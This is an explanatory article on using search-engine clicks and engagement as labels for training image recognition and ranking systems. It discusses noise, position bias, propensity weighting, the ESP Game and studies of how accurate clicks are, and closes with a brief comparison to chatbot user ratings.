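# User clicks and engagement as training labels, from image search to language models

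## Search clicks as labels for images

Image search engines record which pictures people click for each search phrase. In the 2000s researchers began using these records as labels describing what a picture shows, because collecting them cost almost nothing extra. Companies now train language models partly on a related kind of record, the ratings and behaviour of chatbot users.

When a person types "windmill" into an image search engine and clicks one of the thumbnails, the search engine adds a line to its click log, the record of which results people clicked for which query. That line pairs the word "windmill" with the picture, and the count for the pair goes up if other people make the same choice. *Building concept detectors using noisy clickthrough data*, a summary of work by Ioannis Sarafis, Christos Diou, Anastasios Delopoulos and others, illustrates this with real clicks from Microsoft's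 Bing on queries containing "windmill". It describes a click log as a list of triplets (Qᵢ, Iⱼ, Nᵢⱼ), where Nᵢⱼ is the number of times users clicked image Iⱼ after typing query Qᵢ. These triplets do not record who clicked, what else was on the screen, or what the person did next.

Pairs of queries and clicked pictures are useful because most image-recognition programs learn from labeled examples rather than hand-written rules. In this method, called supervised learning, someone collects many pictures and attaches the right answer, or label, to each, such as "windmill" or "lighthouse". A training procedure then adjusts the program until its answers agree with the labels. A click label is a query used as a picture's label because someone clicked the picture for that query.

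The woman who clicked on the windmill did not intend to label anything. Her click is implicit feedback, which is evidence of a person's judgement that others infer from her behaviour. Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a rating. Search researchers had worked with explicit feedback for decades. *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* (Kelly and Teevan, 2003) gives examples in which people had to specify keywords, or select and mark documents. Such requests take time, and *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005) points out that they can also change how people search. The woman would have clicked on the windmill anyway, so her feedback required no such request.

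### What image search had to work with

Image search in the 2000s was mostly text search. *Exploiting Captions for Web Data Mining* surveyed the commercial search engines for pictures and other media, including those of Google, AltaVista and Lycos, and found that all of them relied primarily on text near the picture. This was still largely true in 2012. Google's *1000 Words About Images* (2012), a guide for website owners, lists the page's text and title, the image's filename, the wording of links to it and its "alt text" (a description that the page's author can add). The guide mentions computer vision only as something that Google "may use" to work out what a picture shows.

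Text near a picture often describes it poorly. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), von Ahn and Dabbish reported that Google's first result for "car" was a map of Chicago. The file was named car.gif and came from the directions section of a University of Chicago map site, so it presumably showed drivers how to get there.

The usual measure of such errors is precision, the share of selected items that are correct. Schroff, Criminisi and Zisserman (2011), in *Harvesting Image Databases from the Web*, downloaded the results of Google Image Search for 18 kinds of object and sorted them by hand. Precision averaged 39% and was 32% for "shark". These figures cover everything they downloaded, up to Google's limit of 1,000 images a query, so they probably understate precision on the first page, which is all that many people look at. But they are the relevant figures for somebody who wants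 a thousand pictures of sharks to train a program.

Names caused the irrelevant results in that study, since few of the search words had two dictionary meanings, as "bank" does. A search for sharks returned the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, and a search for camels returned cigarettes. "Airplane" returned airports, paper aeroplanes and airline food. A search engine could avoid some of these results by indexing selectively. According to *A High-Recall Self-Improving Web Crawler*, AltaVista achieved respectable precision by indexing only "easy" pages, such as those of photograph libraries, where each page held one image and an easily found caption. This left out relevant pictures on messier pages.

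The other way to get a correct description was to have a person write one. Von Ahn and Dabbish called manual labelling "tedious and thus extremely costly", and Schroff and colleagues called building large, precise image databases "an arduous manual task".

Clicks provided human judgements of images without anyone having to label them by hand. A page that repeats the word "shark" may contain a hockey logo, but a person looking for the fish will see that it is a logo and not click on it. Clicks were also plentiful. *Random Walks on the Click Graph* (Craswell and Szummer, 2007) used 14 days of web usage data with 12.5 million clicks on the results of several commercial image search engines, which linked queries to images in 5.9 million distinct pairs.

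### Noise and sparsity

Craswell and Szummer, both then at Microsoft Research, treated each of these pairs as only a "weak indication of relevance". It shows only that someone decided to look at the item after seeing its summary in the results. They named two defects of click data, defined from the searcher's point of view. Noise is clicked items that are not relevant, and sparsity is relevant items that nobody clicked.

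According to Craswell and Szummer, noise is a milder problem in image search than in web search. A web searcher decides what to click from a few lines of text and may find that the page is about something else. An image searcher has already seen a small copy of each image and can compare several at a glance, so she makes fewer speculative clicks. Still, about a quarter of the clicked images that Craswell and Szummer judged were irrelevant. They could not break that quarter down by cause, but they suggested several. The faces in a group photograph may be too small to make out until the searcher opens the picture. Two people who type the same words may want different things. Their own standard was also strict: for the query "vassily kandinsky" they would have rejected a painting by Miró, although a searcher who did not know the two painters well might click on it.

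Click data is sparse because users see very few of the available items in any search. Most queries in a log have only a few clicked results. In Craswell and Szummer's data, a picture of a boxer puppy had clicks for only one query, "boxer puppies", though "boxer pup" and "baby boxer" would have described it equally well.

Click labels are also somewhat circular, because users can click only on images the search engine has already found, mainly by matching text. A good photograph of a windmill on a page that never uses the word may not appear in a search for "windmill", and then it cannot collect a click. Clicks can filter out many of the images that text-based search returns by mistake, but they help much less with the images it misses.

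Noise and sparsity produce opposite errors in training data. Noise puts pictures of other things among the windmills, while sparsity leaves some windmills out. The omissions are harmless unless someone treats a missing click as evidence that a picture doesn't show a windmill. But a program learning to recognise windmills also needs examples of what is not a windmill, and the obvious place to find them is among the pictures nobody clicked for that word. Sarafis and his co-workers drew their negative examples from a pool of this kind, made up of images whose associated queries had no measurable relevance to the concept. Some real windmills could end up in such a pool because few people had come across them.

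### Match, preference and satisfaction

The word "relevant" can refer to any of three things that a click might be evidence for. A match means that the picture shows what the query names, a preference means that the person liked it better than the others on the page, and satisfaction means that she got what she came for. These are easy to confuse because an ordinary successful search involves all three.

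Suppose a user searches for "windmill" and immediately clicks the top-left thumbnail, which shows a Dutch windmill. She would have preferred an image three rows down, but she never scrolled that far. People tend to click a result partly because of where it is shown (position bias), so her click is good evidence that the image matches her search but poor evidence that she prefers it to the other results.

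Now suppose her search for "windmill" returns bad results: a field of tulips, a pub called the Windmill, and some wind turbines. She wants an old grain mill but sees none, so she clicks on a turbine as the closest thing. The log records the same kind of entry as before, although the click shows only that she preferred the turbine to the other results, not that it matched "windmill" in the sense she meant.

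Suppose a user wants a picture of a windmill to print. She clicks the best one on the page, but it opens too small to print. The picture matches her query and she preferred it to the others, but it doesn't satisfy her need. If she goes back and opens a different picture that prints well, the log will contain two clicks of equal weight, one for the picture she used and one for the picture she gave up on.

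A user can also be satisfied without clicking on a picture of what the query names. A man who types "windmill" to find a pub's logo may click on the logo and leave happy, but using his click as a label puts a logo in a collection of windmills. A child who wants to know how many sails a windmill has can count them in the thumbnails and get her answer without clicking, so the log has no record of her satisfaction.

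In ordinary web search, a click is better evidence that the user preferred one result to another than that the result matched the query. In *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they searched and compared their clicks with manual relevance judgements. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". Clicks were difficult to treat as absolute judgements of relevance, but relative preferences derived from them were reasonably accurate on average.

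A click alone is weak evidence of satisfaction. Fox and colleagues compared people's behaviour with their explicit satisfaction ratings and found an association. The best models for individual pages combined the click with the time spent and how the person left the result or ended the session.

Image clicks may not have the same strengths and weaknesses as clicks on web results. A thumbnail shows most of what a searcher needs to judge a match, while a line or two of text about a web page does not. Clicks are therefore probably most reliable as evidence of a match when the results are images, and a match is what a training label needs to establish. The bare triplets described earlier are much less useful for inferring preference or satisfaction, because a click count doesn't record which pictures the person saw and passed over or what they did afterwards.

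### The ESP Game and Google Image Labeler

The best-known alternative in those years was to get people to type labels for fun. Von Ahn and Dabbish, at Carnegie Mellon University, put the ESP Game online in August 2003. The game paired strangers at random and showed both the same image. Each had to guess what the other was typing, but they could not communicate or see each other's words. Once both had entered the same word, it became a label for the image and the pair moved on. A round lasted two and a half minutes, and pairs who agreed on 15 images earned a large bonus.

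Players described the picture without being told to, because it was the only thing the two strangers had in common and describing it was the easiest way to agree. To get past general words such as "man", the game banned labels from earlier rounds as taboo words. Random pairing made it hard to cheat by agreeing on a word beforehand, and the system also checked that partners had different internet addresses. When too few people were online, a lone player could play against a recording of another player's earlier game.

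In four months, 13,630 unpaid players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. This required building and running the game, as well as roughly 11,000 hours of the players' time. That estimate uses the average rate of 3.89 labels a minute per pair and assumes every game had two live players.

The labels did well in von Ahn and Dabbish's tests. They took 20 images with at least six labels each and showed 15 people the first six labels for every image. On average, the raters said they would use 85% of the labels to describe the image to someone who could not see it, and that 1.7% had nothing to do with it. The sample was small and came from the minority of images that already had many labels, but the error rate is so low that it seems safe to conclude the labels were generally good.

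Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic (2007) argued in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that the scoring rewarded obvious words, since players were most likely to agree on them. They wrote a program that played without looking at the image, choosing its guesses using the labels already present and statistics about which labels tend to occur together. It agreed with its human partner on 69% of images, and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. Labels that can be guessed without seeing the image add little information, even though they may well be correct.

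Click logs seem to provide more specific labels. People who search for pictures usually have something definite in mind, and the queries that Craswell and Szummer sampled from their log included "fiat bravo 2007", "matthew macfadyen" and "catalonia map". Random players of von Ahn and Dabbish's labeling game would more likely have settled on "car", "man" and "map" for the same pictures. Von Ahn and Dabbish recognized this limitation and proposed separate "theme rooms" where players who knew a subject could supply more specific words.

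Google licensed the game, as von Ahn confirmed to Search Engine Watch in *Google Images Labeler*, and launched its own version, Google Image Labeler, in 2006. Von Ahn and Dabbish had calculated that 5,000 people playing around the clock could give one label to each of the 425 million images in Google's index in 31 days. The original game did not reach that scale in its early years. *ESPgame and image labeling*, a blog post about a dataset of 67,000 images from the game, remarked that it "hasn't managed to label the web yet". Google announced the end of Image Labeler in *A fall spring-clean* (2011), a list of products it was closing or merging, but did not say how many labels it had gathered. Click logs grow as long as people search, so they don't depend on people wanting to keep playing a game.

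A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer may likewise mean that the answer is correct, that it is better than another answer, or that it solved the user's problem. A company that trains a model on thumbs-ups has to know which of these it is rewarding, because users can be pleased with a wrong answer.

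## What clicks reveal in web search, and how to correct for position

A person who skips two search results and clicks the third has compared the three, at least roughly. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, used such comparisons to train a ranking function, which decides the order of search results. His log recorded the query, the ranking shown and the links clicked.

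A click in such a log is not a reliable sign that the page is relevant, as Joachims showed with data from LASER, a search engine for the computer science pages at Carnegie Mellon. LASER had used three ranking methods that people judged to be substantially different in quality. Yet over about 1,400 queries, the average rank of the clicked links was nearly the same for all three, at 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04. Joachims's explanation was that people look at only the first ten or so links and click the most promising ones, whether those are good or bad.

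### Clicks as preferences

Joachims therefore read each click as a comparison. If a person clicks a result, his rule treats that result as preferred to every result above it that she did not click.

Suppose a search for the history of windmills returns a pub, a shop selling garden ornaments and an encyclopedia article, in that order. If the searcher clicks only the article, the rule gives two preferences, article over pub and article over shop. If she clicks the pub and the article, it gives only article over shop. If she clicks only the pub, it gives none, because she may never have looked at the other two. The rule depends on people reading from the top down, so that anyone who clicks the third result has also looked at the first two.

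To learn from these pairs, Joachims described how each page d matched a query q with a list of numbers φ(q, d). These recorded such things as how many words the two shared and whether Google put the page in its top ten. The page's score was w·φ(q, d), a weighted sum of those numbers. For every preference of page a over page b, training tried to satisfy

w·φ(q, a) ≥ w·φ(q, b) + 1 − ξ,

where ξ is zero if a beats b by a clear margin and grows as a falls short. The procedure, known as a ranking support vector machine, chooses the weights w that minimise ½ w·w + C Σξ. The constant C sets how heavily violated preferences count against the simplicity of the weights. Clicks that contradict one another do not stop the training, since it can violate some preferences to satisfy more of the others.

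Joachims tried this on Striver, a search engine he built to combine the results of Google, MSNSearch, Excite, AltaVista and Hotbot. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it in November 2001, and he trained on 260 of their queries. He then merged the learned ranking with a rival ranking into a single list, so that a user reading from the top would at any point have seen almost equal numbers of links from each. In the comparison with Google, users clicked more of the learned ranking's links on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13. The other 46 queries were ties or had no clicks.

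That is a good result for 260 queries, but it does not show that Striver was better than Google for everyone. Striver used Google's own rankings as an input, and its learned weights favoured a site of scientific papers, which suited this group.

### What people looked at before clicking

Joachims and colleagues ran an eye-tracking study at Cornell to test whether people read search results from the top down. They published first results in 2004, more in 2005 and a fuller account in 2007. In the first phase, 34 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions. For five of these they had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and for the other five a fact, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. The researchers got usable eye-movement data from 29 of the students.

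For the second phase, the researchers recruited 22 more students, 16 of whom provided usable data, and varied the order of the search results. One group saw Google's normal ranking, another saw it with the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected anything.

On average, people read downwards. They looked at the first two results almost equally often and at the rest much less, with another drop around the sixth or seventh, where they had to scroll. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 82.6% of the time and at the first 73.9%. They rarely looked far below the result they clicked, although about half the time they had looked at the one immediately beneath it. These percentages are probably a little low, because the eye-tracker missed some looks. It recorded a look at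 the top result before only 90.6% of the clicks on that result.

Clicks also depended on the quality of the results. When the researchers reversed the ranking, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so people were going further down to find the good results. Joachims and colleagues call clicks informative in this sense.

Joachims and colleagues call clicks biased for two reasons. The first is trust in the search engine. In the group with the top two results swapped, human judges preferred the top result on 16 of the pages where the student clicked just one of the two. Students chose the top result on 15 of them. On the 17 such pages where the judges preferred the second result, students still chose the top one 10 times. The numbers are small, but the normal ranking produced the same pattern. People looked at both results about equally often, so the pattern can't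 be explained by students failing to see the second one. The researchers suspected that the students trusted Google to put the best result first.

The other bias comes from the surrounding results. When the ranking was reversed, students clicked on results that the judges considered worse, with an average rank of 2.45 in the judges' order, compared with 2.10 normally. People accept worse results when those near the top are poor. A click therefore isn't a fixed grade for a page, because it depends on the page's position and the results around it.

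Reading clicks as preferences avoids much of this. A person who skips the top result has overridden her trust in the search engine, and she is comparing results from the same list. To see how accurate such preferences were, Joachims and colleagues asked other people to judge the relevance of the results. These judges ranked the summaries that Google displayed and, in the second phase, the pages too. The table gives the share of each rule's preferences that agreed with the judges'. Guessing would score 50%.

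| Preference drawn from the clicks | Summaries, first phase | Summaries, second phase | Pages, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked result over every skipped result above it | 80.8% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| Last clicked result over every skipped result above it | 83.1% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Clicked result over a skipped result just above it | 82.3% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| Clicked result over an unclicked result just below it | 84.1% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
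| Later click over earlier click | 67.2% | 46.9% | 64.3% |
| Clicked result over results skipped in an earlier query | – | 70.2% | 68.0% |
| Last clicked result over results skipped in an earlier query | – | 68.7% | 66.2% |
| Clicked result over a result clicked in an earlier query | – | 50.6% | 65.8% |
| Clicked result over the top result of an earlier query with no clicks | – | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| Clicked result over the top two results of an earlier query with no clicks | – | 84.2% | 84.5% |
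| Top result of a later query over top result of an earlier one | – | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| *Agreement between two judges* | *89.5%* | *82.5%* | *86.4%* |

The 2002 rule, in the top row, performed well. On summaries in the second phase, it agreed with the judges about as often as they agreed with one another, although they had larger sets of results to rank in that phase, which probably lowered their agreement. On the pages themselves, the rule's agreement with the judges was about eight points lower than the judges' agreement with one another. Some of that gap must come from summaries that made pages look more relevant than they were.

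The 84.1% accuracy of preferring a clicked result to the one below it is less impressive than it looks, because that rule always agrees with the order Google chose. If someone blindly clicked the top result every time, the rule would still score 62.4%. With the results reversed, the rule's accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 83.0% for the 2002 rule.

Searches with no clicks are useful when the user follows them with another search. Someone might type "oed", click nothing, then type "oxford english dictionary" and click a result. The rules for this case rank the clicked page above the top results of the abandoned search, and about 84% to 85% of these preferences were right. The rules can also link a page to a query whose words it doesn't contain. Rules that use only a single list of results can't do this if the page is missing from that list.

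These findings come from a few dozen web-savvy Cornell undergraduates using one search engine. Other people probably also tend to start at the top of the results, but the percentages may well differ.

### Modelling where people look

Every preference produced by the 2002 rule puts a lower result above a higher one, so a program trained on them could satisfy them all by reversing the list. Joachims guarded against this by adding 50 artificial preferences for each clicked page, each ranking it above a randomly chosen page. Another approach is to estimate how likely people were to look at each position and correct the clicks for that.

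The simplest version is the examination model:

P(click) = P(examined at this position) × P(clicked if examined).

The first factor, the chance that someone examines a result, depends only on its position. The second, the chance that they click it once they have examined it, depends only on the result and the query. If people examine the fifth position in 40% of searches and click a certain page half the times they examine it, they will click that page in 20% of the searches where it appears fifth, but only the 50% depends on the page.

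Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, worked with Onno Zoeter and Bill Ramsey to test where position bias comes from. They altered the rankings of a major search engine, recorded how the clicks changed, and compared four explanations:

- People look at every result and judge each on its merits, so that position has no effect.
- Some people click the top result indiscriminately.
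- Attention simply declines from one rank to the next, as in the examination model.
- People read from the top and leave as soon as they find something worthwhile. This is the cascade model.

The cascade model best explained clicks near the top of the page. Neither indiscriminate clicking nor a simple decline in attention fitted the data well. For lower results, according to the blog post *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data* (2007), the most accurate explanation was that position has no effect. Craswell and Taylor's team suggested that people may take the first good result near the top, but look over the whole page before choosing if nothing there is good enough.

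In the cascade model, the chance that someone sees a result depends on what is above it. If rᵢ is the probability that a person who sees result i clicks it, then

P(click on result i) = rᵢ × (1 − r₁) × … × (1 − rᵢ₋₁).

Suppose users read down the results and stop at their first click, and half of those who see a certain page click it. Ranked second, below an equally attractive page, it would get clicks in 25% of searches. Below a page that 90% of people click, it would get clicks in only 5%. The examination model assumes the second result is equally likely to be seen in both cases, so its estimate of the page's quality would wrongly depend on the page above it.

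Attention also varies with the kind of search and the page layout. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) points out that people looking for a particular website may examine results differently from people exploring a broad topic, so using one set of examination probabilities for all queries can be wrong. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues, in *Cross-Positional Attention for Debiasing Clicks*, argue that neither a simple position effect nor a fixed reading order carries over well to modern interfaces. For example, people can scan a grid of thumbnails in several directions. Hager's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026), continues the work on better models.

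### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

A search engine can correct for position by dividing an image's clicks by the estimated number of times people examined it. Suppose it shows two images 1,000 times each for the same query. Image A sits near the top, where people examine it 90% of the time, and gets 270 clicks. Image B sits lower down, where people examine it 30% of the time, and gets 180 clicks. People therefore examined A about 900 times and B about 300 times, so they clicked A about 30% of the times they examined it and B about 60%.

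| | Showings | Chance of examination | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1,000 | 0.9 | 270 | 270 / 0.9 = 300 |
| Image B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 180 | 180 / 0.3 = 600 |

The weighted figures estimate how many clicks each image would have received if people had examined it every time. B now leads by two to one. Statisticians call the probability in the denominator a propensity, and the method propensity weighting.

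Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, showed how to train a ranking function this way. For a given search, let r(y) be 1 if result y is relevant to that person and 0 if it isn't. A good ranking puts the relevant results near the top, so one measure of how bad a new ranking is would be the sum of the ranks it gives them:

Δ = Σ rank(y) · r(y).

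Nobody can compute this from a click log directly, because the log reveals relevance only for results the person examined. Let p(y) be the probability that she examined y at the position where the old ranking put it. Assume for now that she clicks a result exactly when she examines it and it is relevant. The estimate is then a sum over the clicked results only:

estimate of Δ = Σ rank(y) / p(y).

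A relevant result adds rank(y) / p(y) to this sum with probability p(y), and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution is p(y) × rank(y) / p(y), which is rank(y). Irrelevant results never contribute. The average of the estimate therefore equals Δ, provided p(y) is above zero for every relevant result. Training then searches for the ranking function with the lowest total over the whole log.

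The sum includes only clicked results, so a missing click is not treated as evidence that a result is irrelevant. Sparse clicks make this mistake a risk for image labels.

The same arithmetic applies wherever people respond to only some of what they see. The 2016 paper mentions film ratings, where viewers choose which films to rate. Chatbot users also choose which answers to rate.

### When mistaken clicks cancel out

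People sometimes click irrelevant results and pass over relevant ones. Joachims and colleagues therefore assume that people click an examined result with probability ε₊ if it is relevant and ε₋ if it isn't. Weighted clicks then no longer estimate Δ correctly, but with enough data, training still finds the best available ranking function.

To see why, take two rankings of the same results and write δ(y) for the difference between the ranks they give to y. With noisy clicks, the average difference between their estimated scores is

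Σ δ(y) · [ε₋ + (ε₊ − ε₋) · r(y)].

The ranks in a list of ten add up to 55 in any order, so the differences δ(y) add up to zero and the term with only ε₋ drops out. This leaves the true difference between the rankings multiplied by (ε₊ − ε₋). If ε₊ is greater than ε₋, the better ranking still scores better. With ε₊ at 0.8 and ε₋ at 0.1, an image that is always relevant would average 80 weighted clicks per 100 showings and one that is never relevant would average 10, which puts them in the right order even though both counts are off.

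This result requires strong conditions. People must be more likely to click relevant results than irrelevant ones, and both probabilities must be the same for every result, query and position. The examination probabilities must be correct, and every ranked result must have some chance of being examined, or the ε₋ terms will not cancel.

The eye-tracking study gives a reason to doubt that the click probabilities are the same at every position. If people trust the top position, they will make more mistaken clicks there, even on results they have examined. The 2016 paper notes that the click probabilities can vary with position to allow for this. Misleading pictures are harder to correct for, because collecting more clicks does not average out an error that people share. For example, a realistic toy shark may attract mistaken clicks from most people who want a photograph of the animal, while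 an ice hockey logo attracts few.

Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks generated from human relevance ratings made for Yahoo. With about a third of the clicks on irrelevant results, propensity weighting approached the performance of training on the full set of ratings as the number of clicks grew. Training that ignored position hardly improved with more data. The weighted method kept its advantage when 59.8% of the clicks were on irrelevant results. However, the simulations favored the method because the clicks came from the same kind of model that the correction relies on.

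A trial on a working search engine for scientific articles is better evidence. The team trained on 21 days of clicks and compared rankings by merging them into one list, much as Joachims had done in 2002. The ranking trained with propensity weighting beat the engine's hand-made ranking on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a ranking trained without correcting for position, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

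### Wrong probabilities and unseen results

The correction depends on accurate examination probabilities, which a click log does not contain. The 2016 team estimated them by swapping the top result with one at a random position down to the 21st, then comparing how often people clicked the same result in each place. They attributed any difference to position. If image A's clicks fell from 270 to 90 per 1,000 showings when it took B's place, people would be examining that place a third as often as A's original place. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every probability by the same number does not change the order of the rankings.

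Swapping makes some people's results worse, which is why Wang, Golbandi and colleagues at Google object to randomising results on live traffic. The 2016 trial needed only seven days of swaps, and swapping single results does less damage than shuffling the whole list. But the team had no measurements for positions below the 21st and reused the value for the 21st.

Errors in these probabilities can undo the correction. If people really examined image B 60% of the time, its weighted count should be 180 / 0.6 = 300, which ties with A. If they examined it 90% of the time, the count should be 200, and A is better. An estimate of 10% would count each of B's 180 clicks ten times, for a total of 1,800. In the simulations, setting small probabilities too low did harm, while setting them somewhat too high still worked better than ignoring position.

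Small probabilities also make the estimate unstable, because a few chance clicks can get very large weights. In the simulations, ignoring position worked better than propensity weighting when there were few clicks. A common remedy, called clipping, raises every probability below some threshold to that threshold, which makes the estimate more stable but lets some of the position bias back in. With a threshold of 0.5, image B would count for 360 instead of 600 and would still lead. With a threshold of 0.7, it would count for about 257 and fall behind.

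None of this is possible with image-click triplets alone, because they record neither an image's position nor how often the search engine showed it. With only those counts, a researcher cannot tell an image like A from one like B.

An image that the search engine never shows has no clicks and no chance of being examined, so its weighted count would be zero divided by zero. *An Offline Metric for the Debiasedness of Click Models* (2023) treats this as a separate problem, selection bias. Clipping changes the denominator but still leaves no clicks to weight, and neither a complete log nor a longer one helps. A ranking trained on such a log may keep favouring whatever was already prominent, a cycle that Karra Taniskidou, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Nudging neural click prediction models to pay attention to position*. The search engine has to show the image to some people to learn from clicks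 whether they want it.

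## How often image clicks matched the picture

Craswell and Szummer found that 75% of the clicked images they judged were relevant to the query. Nine years later, in *Leveraging User Interaction Signals for Web Image Search* (2016), O'Hare, de Juan and colleagues took this to mean that clicks are "a very strong indicator of relevance for image search". But the figure comes from a few hundred images and depends a good deal on how Craswell and Szummer chose and judged them.

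### What the 75% counts

Craswell and Szummer were testing ways to find relevant images that nobody had clicked for a given query, and they needed judged images to score the results. Measuring how accurate clicks are was not their goal.

Craswell and Szummer started with their 14-day log of 12.5 million clicks. They removed images that people had reached through only one query, then queries that led to only one image, which cut the log from 5.9 million query-image pairs to 1.1 million. They note that this may also have reduced the noise. An image that people clicked for two different queries is less likely to be there because of a single mistaken click, so the share of relevant images in the whole log may be lower than 75%.

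They then sampled queries at random, giving a rare query the same chance as a popular one. They rejected pornographic queries and those too difficult to judge, which left 45. For each query they judged the top 20 images from every method they were testing, making 2,278 judgements in total. They could read up on a query first, and they saw each image at full size without knowing how it was connected to the query in the log.

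Most of those pictures had no clicks for their query, and the 75% covers only the ones that did. The simplest method in the test listed up to 20 of a query's clicked images, ranked by number of clicks. It returned 263 images for the 45 queries, and its score implies that about 196 were relevant. A random sample of 263 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The real uncertainty is greater because one misunderstood query could affect the results for several pictures.

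The 75% is also a share of images, and the share of correct clicks could be quite different. Suppose a search engine shows ten windmills and ten other images to 20 people, who click each windmill 60% of the time and each other image 10% of the time. The windmills collect about 120 clicks and the other images about 20, so 86% of the clicks are correct. But with 20 people looking, nearly nine of the ten other images will have at least one click. If a researcher counts every clicked image once, precision is only 53%. Precision falls further as the log grows, unless the researcher discards images with few clicks.

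A relevant image can still get a bad label. One of the 45 queries was "robbie williams feel", which names a singer and one of his songs. A photograph of Williams might be a reasonable result, but "feel" does not describe anything in it. Another was "psp background", a request for a picture to put on the screen of a handheld games console, and that picture could show almost anything. Tsikrika, Diou and colleagues (2010) note in *Reliability and effectiveness of clickthrough data for automatic image annotation* that queries tend to describe a picture's context as well as its content, while people who label pictures by hand go by what they can see.

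### Image clicks compared with text clicks

Helen Ashman's research group at the University of South Australia tested how reliably a click showed that an image matched a search term, in a user study with more than 67 participants (Smith, Brien and Ashman, 2012, *Evaluating implicit judgments from image search clickthrough data*). They concluded that image clicks can be more reliable than clicks in text search. They also found evidence that the search engine's precision affects click accuracy when people are looking for information. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but no accuracy rates by query type or precision level.

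Smith and Ashman had reported similar results in 2009. O'Hare and colleagues quote them as concluding that image clicks were "considerably more accurate in general" than clicks on documents. In their study too, reliability depended on the type of query and the precision of the results.

Like Craswell and Szummer, Smith and colleagues attribute the accuracy of image clicks partly to thumbnails, which show people more of each result before they choose. Someone who clicks a web link is partly guessing what the page contains, but someone who clicks a picture of a windmill has usually already checked the picture and wants, say, a larger copy or the page it came from.

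The layout may help too. Smith and colleagues note that image results have a less obvious order than a list of links. People therefore probably have less reason to click a picture just because the search engine put it first.

Caon, Truran and Ashman (2012), in *Finding synonyms and other semantically-similar terms from coselection data*, report that earlier tests by Ashman's group had found text clicks reliable. They suggest that ambiguous queries and experimental design may explain other researchers' poor results.

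In their own experiment, text searches did better than image searches. They took two years of searches from the computer science school of a British university, where many students were looking up the same assignment topics. If a student clicked two results in one search, the researchers treated those results as related. They grouped related results for each search term, linked terms whose groups overlapped, and had people check whether the linked terms were similar in meaning. Before filtering, 29% of the links from image searches were wrong, compared with about 1% from text searches.

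This result doesn't contradict the 2012 user study, because it came from testing links between search terms, not the clicks themselves. There was also much less image data, since only about 5% of the searches were for images. But the result means that more accurate clicks won't necessarily produce more accurate data once a program has combined them.

### Labels carried over from web pages

People's clicks on web pages could also provide labels for the pictures on those pages. In 2009, according to Tsikrika and colleagues, Ashman and colleagues labelled images with the words of queries for which people had clicked either the image or a web page containing it.

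The labels that came through web pages were worse. Ashman's group ran a follow-up experiment to see how much of the difference came from web clicks being less accurate in the first place. It confirmed that clicks in image search gave better classifications.

When a program labels every picture on a clicked page with the search term, some labels can be wrong even if the page was what the person wanted. Suppose a search for "windmill" leads to a travel diary with ten pictures, three of which show windmills. Only 30% of the labels will be correct. If a fifth of the clicked pages have nothing to do with windmills and the rest are like the diary, the share falls to 24%. A click in image search avoids this problem because the person chose one particular picture.

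### Why people click the wrong picture

Craswell and Szummer suggested that small thumbnails may account for some of the irrelevant images in their sample. Someone who searches for "windmill" and can't tell whether a tiny white tower is a windmill or a lighthouse may click to find out. If it is a lighthouse, the log still pairs the image with "windmill". A click count can't distinguish this click from one by someone who was certain.

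Ambiguous queries produce a different kind of error. The 45 queries included "bunkers", which could mean military shelters or golf course hazards, and "god of war", which could mean a video game or Mars. If two people search with different meanings in mind and each clicks the picture they wanted, a judge who considers only one meaning can mark half the clicks as wrong. This is a problem for training because both kinds of picture end up under one label.

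People also click out of curiosity. A picture of a man dressed as a windmill may attract clicks because it is out of place among pictures of real windmills.

Attractiveness is a more persistent problem, because many people share the same taste. O'Hare and colleagues cite a study by Geng and others in which users asked for image results that were "high quality", "colorful", "sharp" and "beautiful". The users rated these qualities above relevance, probably because the study showed them top results from commercial search engines, which were mostly relevant already. But in a search for windmills, a beautiful sunset with no windmill may get more clicks than a dull photograph of a windmill.

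Finally, some people get what they need from the thumbnail and never click. This adds no wrong labels by itself, but it may leave out some correct ones, since people are most likely to understand the clearest pictures at a glance, and a doubtful picture gives them a reason to look closer. The click count alone doesn't show how often this happens.

### Hovers, dwell time and visits to the source page

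A search engine can record more than clicks. O'Hare and colleagues used six months of logs from Yahoo, covering July to December 2014, to see whether other behaviour would improve the ranking of images. At the time, people using some image search engines could rest the mouse on a thumbnail for a second or two to see a larger version. Clicking opened a preview page, where they could move on to the next picture or follow a link to the web page that the picture came from. The team defined several measures from these actions:

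- The *hover-through rate* is the number of times people hovered over an image for a query, divided by the number of times the search engine displayed it for that query.
- The *converted hover rate* is the share of those hovers that people followed with a click in the same session.
- *Dwell time* is how long a person kept an image open on the preview page. The team treated anything under half a second as a skip.
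- The *referral page click-through rate* is the number of visits to the image's source page, divided by the number of times people viewed the image on the preview page.

*A Large-Scale Study of User Image Search Behavior on the Web* (Park, O'Hare and colleagues, 2015) found eight to ten times as many hovers as clicks, so hovers offered far more data. A hover followed by a click might also be better evidence than a click alone, since the person saw a larger picture before deciding whether to click.

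To test the measures, professional editors at Yahoo made 221,920 judgements of images for 9,272 popular queries. They judged relevance and picture quality separately, and the team combined the two into a grade from bad to perfect, with irrelevant pictures always graded bad regardless of their quality.

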